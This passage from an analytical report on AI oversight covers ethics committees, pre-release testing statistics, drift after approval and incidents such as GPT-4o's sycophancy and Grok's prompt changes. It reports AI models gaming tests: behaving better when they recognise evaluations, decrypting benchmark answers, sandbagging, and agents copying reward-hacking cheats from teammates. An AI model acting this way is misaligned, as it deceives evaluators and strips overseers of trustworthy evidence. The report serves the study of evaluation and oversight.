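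*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year, when it handled 41 proposals. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, misuse of the results, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

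The design addresses two of the five properties. Because funding depends on review, every proposal in the programme reaches the panel, and applicants cannot ignore its response. The results are more modest than they look, because researchers were reporting on their own projects to the university that had funded them, and nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had skipped the review. A changed design is also not necessarily less harmful. The panel has the most influence over a project before the grant is paid. A company could copy the idea by making budget or computing time depend on review, and could go further by releasing them in stages.

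For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology company workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Ethical concerns were hard to express in the metrics managers used to judge success, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on to hear about products. Many took a personal risk when they raised a problem, especially those from marginalised backgrounds. Interviews cannot establish how common this is across the industry, but they help to explain why an ethics committee may hear about few problems, since raising one can harm a person's career.

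*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out options for a board's responsibilities, legal form, membership, resources and decision-making, including whether its decisions are binding. Legal form most directly affects how easily a company can dissolve the board. A company can close an internal panel at will, but it would find it harder to close a separate legal body with its own money or with rights in the company's charter, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has. Independence also has drawbacks, since outsiders know less about the products and may depend on the company for every document. Hardly anyone has tested which of these designs reduce harm.

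A few companies say their internal committees do have power over AI launches. The security chief of BlackLine, which sells accounting software, told TechTarget that its AI governance committee has the final say on ethical and risk questions and can delay or halt a deployment. Timsah said her firm's council had delayed launches over poor documentation and narrowed the scope of some systems. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, but Timsah's describes changed launches, the evidence Neely suggests executives ask for.

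### Delay, and sorting cases by risk

Many managers complain that committees hold up harmless projects. *A Paralysis Prescription*, an essay on Stanford Law School's website, criticizes a consulting firm's white paper that recommended at least seven separate committees and oversight structures for AI. The essay argues that a project would have to wait at each one, and that any single objection would stop it.

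If a project needs approval from four bodies in turn, and each meets monthly on unrelated dates and decides at the first hearing, the project waits two months on average and up to four. If the bodies meet quarterly, the average wait is six months. A team with a small internal tool may reasonably give up, or launch without asking.

More committees can also mean less scrutiny. When seven groups look at a decision, the essay suggests, each may assume that another has done the careful reading, and afterwards nobody can say who was responsible. The essay offers reasoning and no data for this, but the worry is plausible. It allows that hospitals and banks may want deliberate friction, provided they have thought about where to put it. (Banks have long relied on independent challenge to their financial models.)

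Organizations can address both delay and overload by sorting cases by risk and sending the committee only the serious ones. TechTarget's guide reserves formal review for AI that affects areas such as patient care, credit, employment or safety. Existing legal or risk staff can handle internal reporting and small-scale automation. Zapier, which makes software for automating office work, has no separate AI ethics committee and spreads the job across its leadership, legal and technical teams.

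Suppose that 60 of the 1,200 yearly changes in the earlier example are serious. With perfect sorting, the committee could hear all 60 in its monthly meetings. In practice, sorting makes mistakes. If it catches 90% of the serious changes and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the committee receives 54 serious cases and 57 harmless ones, while six serious changes go through without review. The 111 cases it receives are nearly twice what it can hear in monthly meetings, though fortnightly meetings would be enough.

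Those six are hard to find afterwards because they are among 1,089 changes that the sorting marked as harmless. Checking 60 of these at random would double the work of the committee's old monthly schedule and still give it less than a one-in-three chance of finding any of the six. Random checks are a good way to find out if the sorting is badly wrong, but they are likely to miss rare mistakes.

The committee therefore needs cases from people other than the launching team. In the triage example, the nurses' suspicions reached only the IT help desk. If any nurse could put a case on the committee's agenda, the committee might learn within weeks of a change that the sorting had missed. Brandon Sammut of Zapier treats a rise in early reports as a good sign, because it suggests that staff trust the process. However, the extra reports will take up some of the committee's five monthly slots.

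## How much can testing before release show?

A review before release can easily miss rare faults, because testers see a few thousand outputs from a system that may later produce millions.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the testers see no failures, 3/*n* is therefore the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

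After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one failure in 1,000 uses. A chatbot with a million uses a day could therefore pass the tests and still fail 1,000 times a day. The triage model, with 60,000 patients a year, could fail 60 of them. To bring the chatbot's bound down to one failure a day, testers would need three million clean tests. (The same arithmetic decides how many test miles a driverless car needs.)

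The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, or even zero. A fault that affected one use in 100 would almost certainly have appeared in 3,000 trials. But this holds only if the trials are independent. If testers wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 30 times, the 3,000 tests might contain little more information than 100 would, and 100 tests without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 3%.

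### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Testers can learn more from a clean result than the rule of three shows. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a question it refuses in testing might still draw a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the question's *elicitation probability*. For a particular harmful answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without generating thousands of replies.

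Much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest question in every 100 draws a harmful answer once in a million attempts (10^−6), and the riskiest in every 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in questions. The riskiest question in 10,000 would then draw a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who had tested 1,000 questions without one harmful answer would therefore still have good reason to expect harmful answers after launch. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest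 probabilities in the test set.

The researchers tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In a broader comparison, 72% of their forecasts for the single riskiest question were within a factor of ten. These forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

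If a developer forecasts 100 harmful answers a day and is off by a factor of ten, the real number could be 10 or 1,000. That forecast is still more useful than reporting that no harmful answers appeared in testing. The larger weakness is that the test questions and the later questions came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change what they ask, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Their experiments also covered at most 1,000 times as many questions as the test set, well short of the billions of queries that popular models handle.

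Random variation also makes ordinary accuracy scores hard to interpret. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when each had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

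Part of that fall is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the 14% is not an error rate for everyday work. Reviewers should repeat each test several times and report how often every attempt succeeded, because a single-try average would hide an intermittent fault that a hospital or bank would meet every week.

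### Why real use differs from the tests

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. They seldom are, as the nursing home's patients showed in the triage case. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that developers' tests often cover too few kinds of use and rely on prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failures. Difficult prompts push the measured failure rate above the real one, while narrow coverage can hide a failure completely, so adjusting the score in one direction can't correct both problems.

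Williams and colleagues at OpenAI instead replayed real conversations between users and an older model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in these replies, and they used the results as a forecast. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

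When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were on average no better than assuming the new model would behave like the last one. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

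Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not accurately reproduce the model's normal environment, including its tools. Williams and colleagues think engineers can fix much of this. A new kind of product poses a harder problem because it has no earlier conversations to replay. Outside researchers can use public collections of chats, but the results are weaker. OpenAI also warns that older collections may miss current failures because people now use AI differently.

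### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, in April 2025, it had plenty of earlier conversations, standard tests and expert testers to draw on. The update passed review, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it had made the model *sycophantic*. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in unusual detail, although it is OpenAI's account of its own mistake.

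In its review, OpenAI ran the new version on large sets of questions about mathematics, coding, general conversation and personality. Experts also talked to it, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, focused on direct harm by malicious users but also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Then a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to different people and compares the results.

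The question sets generally gave good results, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone were reason enough to hold the update back, and it launched the update because the A/B test users had responded well.

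OpenAI's early explanation was that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that steer a model's training. Together, they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The A/B test also relied partly on their ratings, so the preference that had distorted the training could also make the update look like an improvement. Testing with ten times as many users might have made OpenAI more confident in the result without removing this bias.

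The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many people could have used the faulty version in that time.

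OpenAI then promised to require formal approval of a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a release even if the model's test results were good. The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even small updates.

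The review missed the sycophancy because nobody was measuring it. The rule of three does not explain the failure, since sycophancy was common enough for OpenAI to notice within two days. A better review could have caught it, and OpenAI planned tests that would catch it next time. But the next fault may well be something else nobody has thought to measure, and users can complain about problems no test covers.

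### Models that recognise tests

More realistic tests also make it harder for a model to tell a test from real use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect emissions tests, but language models seem to acquire this ability in training without anyone intending it. If a model fails at a different rate in tests than in use, 3,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound only on its failure rate in tests, and running more of the same tests would not bound its failure rate in use.

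In 2025 researchers mostly measured models' awareness of being tested by reading what the models wrote while they worked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the results. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs in certain tests. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures can miss awareness that a model never puts into words.

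Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. Of the 746 records, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These scores are probably an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, and Li and colleagues did not test whether noticing a test would change how the models behave.

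*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of any of the six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research had also found this ability in Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level in a few months, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

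Whether a model recognises a test matters to a reviewer only if this changes its behaviour, and there is evidence that it can. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, so some of its good behaviour in tests had apparently depended on recognising them.

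*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) found a similar effect in a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On a task that tempted it to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

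Anthropic's audits of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest the effect is not limited to one task. From the model's internal activity, the company judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these figures and objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems right to me, because a choice shaped by a test could be better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made.

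*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the success rate a lot, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose.

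So a safety test may make one model look safer than it is and another look less safe, and a reviewer cannot correct for this by lowering every score by a few points. Capability scores can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

One partial remedy is to compare how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real use. The developer of a model called Beam found similar rates in real use and on its own safety tests, except on a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Another remedy is to replay real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that models showed about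 as much awareness of being tested in replays as in ordinary use, and far less than in traditional tests.

### Less time for harder tests

Outside testers have had less opportunity to try such methods. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share a single connection with a usage cap.

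A cap on use limits what a clean result can show. If a connection allows 1,000 tests a day, three weeks of clean tests put the failure rate below one in 7,000, while three days put it below one in 1,000. These figures assume simple tests. Testing whether an agent can carry out a long cyberattack may take hours per attempt, so testers might manage only a few dozen attempts.

Testing is also becoming more expensive. Models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the scores no longer distinguish between them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

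Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the short deadlines and limited access arise because companies let testers in voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. That may make it hard for a tester to ask for a delay. The article does not show how many testers had this experience, and access probably varies by company. But Chan is describing a weakness in the review itself, which more time, guaranteed access and money could fix.

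### Harm that nobody can undo

Finding the fault in GPT-4o after launch was tolerable because OpenAI could restore the old version. But if a model gave someone workable instructions for a biological weapon, that person would still have them after a rollback, and the first failure could be a disaster. A review before release is the last chance to prevent this kind of harm, even if it catches only some of the dangerous models.

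The argument is even stronger for open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall these models, which also rules out most of the operational controls in the triage example. Once strangers have copies on their own computers, the developer cannot see how the copies are used, limit that use or restore an earlier version, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. The decision to release the weights may therefore be the only one the developer makes that matters. Companies that host copies can monitor their own customers, but no one can monitor every user.

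The rule of three also limits this kind of review less. Testers looking for a dangerous capability want to know whether the model can do something at all when experts push it hard, and one success is enough to show that it can. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the testers may have lacked time or skill, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Someone may also find a better way to draw out the capability a year later, by which time an open-weight model cannot be recalled. This is a reason to require a wider margin of safety before releasing weights than before offering the same model through a service the developer controls.

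Testing before release should therefore focus first on severe harms that people can identify in advance and could not reverse. Williams and colleagues, who built an alternative to traditional tests, still consider those tests crucial for rare, extreme risks. OpenAI made a similar distinction after the GPT-4o episode. It tests extensively for the severe risks it knows about, and relies more on real use to reveal subtle changes in tone or style.

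Some of this testing needs to happen earlier than it does now, because a review at public launch would come too late to prevent harm during training or internal tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable, misaligned model could already do harm at those stages. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test.

For faults that a company can reverse, a long review may be less useful than a moderate one followed by a gradual release. Suppose the company first releases the chatbot with a million uses a day to 1% of its traffic for a week, which gives 70,000 uses. If the model fails once in 1,000 uses, there will be about 70 failures, compared with 7,000 in a week of full release. If there are none, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to about one in 23,000, based on what users actually asked. However, GPT-4o also went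 through a small trial, and OpenAI missed the fault because it was measuring whether people liked the answers. The company has to decide beforehand what would count as a failure, and have someone read enough of the conversations to notice failures it did not expect.

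## What can change after a system is approved?

An approval rests on assumptions about who will use a system, for what, and on what data. The reviewers of the triage model assumed that next year's patients would resemble last year's, and that the hospital would keep running version 1.0. They also assumed that nurses would use the ratings only for triage and would keep checking them. Any of these assumptions can become false while the approval stays on file. Reviewers of AI agents usually also assume that an agent they tested alone will behave the same way among other agents.

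### Data

A review assumes that two things will stay roughly as they were in the test data. One is the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), meaning how common each kind of input is. The other is *P*(*y*|*x*), the chance of an outcome *y* given an input *x*.

The nursing home near the hospital changed *P*(*x*). Suppose the triage model gives level 1 or 2 to 97% of the seriously ill patients under 80 but only 67% of those over 80. If one in ten seriously ill patients is over 80, the overall figure is 94%, as the reviewers found. Once three in ten are over 80, it falls to 88%, although the model is exactly as good for each age group as before. (The missing oxygen readings and version 2.0 could account for the rest of the fall to 86%.)

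A new day ward would change *P*(*y*|*x*). Suppose the hospital used to admit 20 of every 100 patients with mild chest pain and a certain set of readings, and now admits five. The model's inputs for these patients are the same as before, so it still gives each of them a 20% chance of needing a bed, four times too high. Engineers call this kind of change *concept drift*, and call a change in the inputs alone *covariate shift*. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) points out that the two often occur together.

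In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure how quickly models go out of date. They paired each of 32 sets of dated records, on hospital waits, flight delays, weather and share prices, with four standard kinds of prediction model, and simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 pairs. In each simulation, they trained the model on the year of data before a random date and tested it on data from some time after that date. They then divided the model's later mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between prediction and outcome) by its mean squared error when new, so a ratio of 2 meant that the error had doubled.

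Models got worse with age in 91% of the pairs. Some declined slowly, and others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In others, the typical error stayed low but the errors became much more variable, which a monthly average could easily hide. A few models stayed accurate for years.

The 91% includes every pair that got worse, whether by a little or a lot. Many of the pairs are also similar, because 26 of the 32 datasets came from 15 airports and 11 company shares. All four kinds of model predicted numbers, and none was a language model.

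Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift, partly because they had excluded data with abrupt changes. That seems too strong. A fixed model has the same expected error on any date if its data come from an unchanging source, so something in the data must have changed, even if a chart showed nothing alarming. Their other reason is more useful to a reviewer. On one dataset, a neural network became less accurate after a year while a simple linear model stayed accurate, so knowing how much the data have changed is not enough to predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose.

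Holzinger and Colletti tested newer kinds of model on longer records. One set contained 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which the models had to label male or female. Two of the best image models got about 93% right in the period they had trained on, but only about 79% in later years, as hairstyles, clothes and photographs changed. The simplest model fell only from 69% to 62%. A reviewer who picks the model with the best test score may therefore pick the one whose accuracy falls fastest. That model could still be the right choice, since 79% is much better than 62%, but it will need checking sooner. On a different task, sorting research papers by subject, most models lost only about three percentage points.

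Language models also lose accuracy after the training period, and *Temporal Generalization* (2025) describes this loss as widespread, even in models as large as GPT-4 and Gemini. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports that a model trained on one year of hospital records degraded by 11.5% within two years when researchers tested it on records from Duke, while a model built to resist drift degraded by 2.6%. Because these rates differ so much, a fixed schedule, such as a review every two years, will be too infrequent for some systems and more frequent than necessary for others.

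Retraining on recent data is the obvious remedy, but it produces a new model that nobody has reviewed. Vela and colleagues retrained a model of hospital waiting times on different three-month periods. Depending on the period, a patient's gender raised the predicted wait, lowered it or made no difference. The results of a fairness check on one version might therefore not hold for the next.

### The system itself

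Reviewers also assume that people will keep using the system they tested. Many organisations now rent a model that runs on the vendor's computers, and the vendor can change it at any time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software components, where the buyer decides when to adopt a new version. A vendor's change can make the model less accurate, make it refuse requests it used to accept, or break the format that the buyer's other software expects.

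A vendor can change how an AI system behaves without retraining the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists other parts the vendor can alter, including the system prompt, the filters that block harmful content, the documents the model searches, the tools it can use and the rules that route questions to different models. The paper uses the term *silent update* for a change that materially affects users and is made without public disclosure.

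*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall) compared what nine model developers publish. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. Two published a list showing which dated version each general model name currently pointed to. One general name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A buyer can often reduce the problem by asking for a dated version, but the vendor may still be able to change its filters or prompts. The paper measured disclosure, so a low score does not mean that a company changes its models more often than others.

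*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 189 model services from ten providers for changes by sending them hourly requests for over four months and tracking the probabilities used to choose the first word of the reply. It found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the services. Almost all of those services ran open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. The method shows that a service probably changed, but not whether the change mattered to anyone.

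Some changes do matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. Its name had not changed, but in long conversations the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

New tools and permissions can make a model's mistakes more harmful even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose a company approves an agent that looks up customers' orders and makes a mistake in one request out of 1,000. At 10,000 requests a day, it gives ten wrong answers, which staff can correct. The company then allows the agent to pay refunds of up to $500. The same ten mistakes could now cost up to $5,000 a day, a risk the original tests did not measure.

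### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* describes a user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered briefly and then moved on to South Africa.

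Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation that someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 one morning in May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change broke its internal policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts, but it did not name the person. In February, xAI had reversed another prompt change, which had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

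Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code elsewhere in the system had brought old instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others were to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI said these instructions led Grok to go along with hateful posts in the same thread when it should have refused. The update was live for 16 hours. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reports that people could still talk to the bot in private after xAI froze its public account.

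xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend. The new version told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Outsiders cannot easily separate the effects of the two changes, and only xAI has the records of what it ran.

According to xAI, both incidents came from changes to instructions, not from retraining, so a safety test of the underlying model might have given the same result before and after. In May, someone made an unreviewed change even though a rule prohibited it. xAI then promised checks on employees who edit the prompt, but it traced the July fault to code that pulled in old instructions. A reviewer could also have seen nothing wrong with the instruction "reply like a human", because the danger appeared when Grok applied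 it to threads full of extremists.

### People

Reviewers approve a system for a particular purpose, but users may later use it for others. Suppose two in every 100 patients whom the triage model rates at level 4 or 5 are seriously ill. If the rating only decides who joins the fast track, a clinician still sees all 100 patients and has a good chance of noticing the two. If a crowded department began sending low-rated patients home without an examination, the same error rate would be far more dangerous. Dussert (2026) argues more generally in *Who judges the judges?* that an unmodified model can stop complying with the rules once people use it in ways that nobody anticipated when it was evaluated.

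The unapproved departmental projects in EY's March 2026 poll suggest that much use begins outside any approved purpose. The poll did not count approved tools that people had started using for new purposes. Grok is a possible example. Platformer reported that by May 2025, X users had spent months asking it to settle their arguments. A researcher at NewsGuard, which tracks disinformation, told the news agency AFP that people increasingly relied on Grok as a fact-checker, although it had several times rated false Russian claims as true. This is an expert's impression, not a measurement, but it helps explain why the prompt changes mattered, since some of the people reading the altered answers were relying on Grok to settle disputes.

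The review of the triage model also assumed that nurses would catch some of its mistakes. Suppose the model gives six of every 100 seriously ill patients too low a rating, and at first the nurses correct three of those ratings. After a year of mostly good advice from the model, they check less carefully and correct only one. Five of every 100 seriously ill patients are now left with too low a rating, up from three, but a test of the model alone would find no change.

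In the emergency departments that Levin and colleagues studied, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose by about half after the tool was introduced. If the tool caused most of that rise, it had a large influence on nurses' decisions. But nurses may have followed the tool because its advice was good, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether they became less critical over time. A drop in how often nurses overrule the tool would not show this either, because a better model also needs overruling less often. To find out, the hospital would have to track how often nurses overrule the recommendations that later turn out to be wrong. In their survey of monitoring problems, Rao and colleagues list feedback loops between people and AI as hard to capture.

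### Other AI agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether this makes them more likely to cheat. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each piece "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of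 those whose record contained only honest work.

The teammate's example explains only part of the difference between 7% and 94%. Agents in teams also read a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When no teammate had cheated, 30 of 68 agents cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it. In a later experiment with the same model, one accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The accepted cheat still had a big effect, but part of the problem was a badly worded instruction, which a company could rewrite.

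When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always labelled "rejected". Vaid's two explanations are that an accepted cheat may act as permission, and that any visible cheat gives the next agent working code to imitate. If the second explanation is right, rejected work should probably be removed from the shared record, but Vaid did not test this.

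Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Real teams of agents may encounter such tests less often. Cheating also did not always persist. In networks of 256 agents, it rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Results also differed by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models cheat less may depend on the task.

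An approved agent can start to behave differently because someone has connected another agent to it, even though its own version number stays the same. The second agent may belong to a different department or company. Reviewers could catch some of these changes earlier by letting agents see one another's graded work during tests, as Vaid recommends.

### Which changes should void an approval

If any change voided a system's approval, approval would soon become meaningless, because the mix of patients changes every day. The rule would also delay repairs. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night, for example, staff would have had to let the model go on flattering users while reviewers assessed the fix. Some changes are also trivial. Platformer mentions a line in the prompt of Anthropic's Claude saying that Trump was president, which was included because Claude's training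 data ended before he took office.

A narrower rule would count only changes in what the system does. *RADE* (2026) suggests sending the same set of requests to consecutive versions and calculating the share for which the type of outcome differs, for example because one version answers and the next refuses. If 30 of 1,000 outcomes differ, the share is 3%. But 25 of those 30 might be corrections, so *RADE* treats the figure as a guide to which requests need inspection. Some of the difference may also be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites earlier research in which the same version of a GPT model gave a different answer to a repeated question 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

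At the other extreme, an approval could last until the organisation or its vendor announces a new version. Under that rule, neither Grok incident would have prompted a new review, and nor would the nursing home case or any decline in the nurses' attention. Vendors would also have a reason to avoid describing a change as a new version.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a different duty for each kind of change. A large shift in a model's capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. If its answers drifted measurably, the developer would have to update its documentation. The developer would also have to log and disclose changes to components, such as the system prompt or a filter, within a fixed time. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical limits only as illustrations, and admit that developers might tune their models to the chosen tests.

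The proposal suits changes that a developer makes and knows about. But if developers had a week to disclose a change, xAI could have complied in July 2025 long after Grok had stopped praising Hitler. Changes that can do serious harm within hours need a check before they take effect. A duty on developers also would not help the hospital with its new patients, since only the hospital can see them.

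The hospital could instead list the reviewers' assumptions in the approval and decide in advance what to do if each one fails. If the share of seriously ill patients who are over 80 rose above 15%, the analysts would retest the model on that age group, and the rest of the approval would stand. A new version of the model would need full validation before use. Any proposal to use the ratings to decide which patients to send home would go to the committee as a new case. Someone would still have to choose the 15% threshold, and the failure of an assumption that nobody wrote down would not trigger a review.

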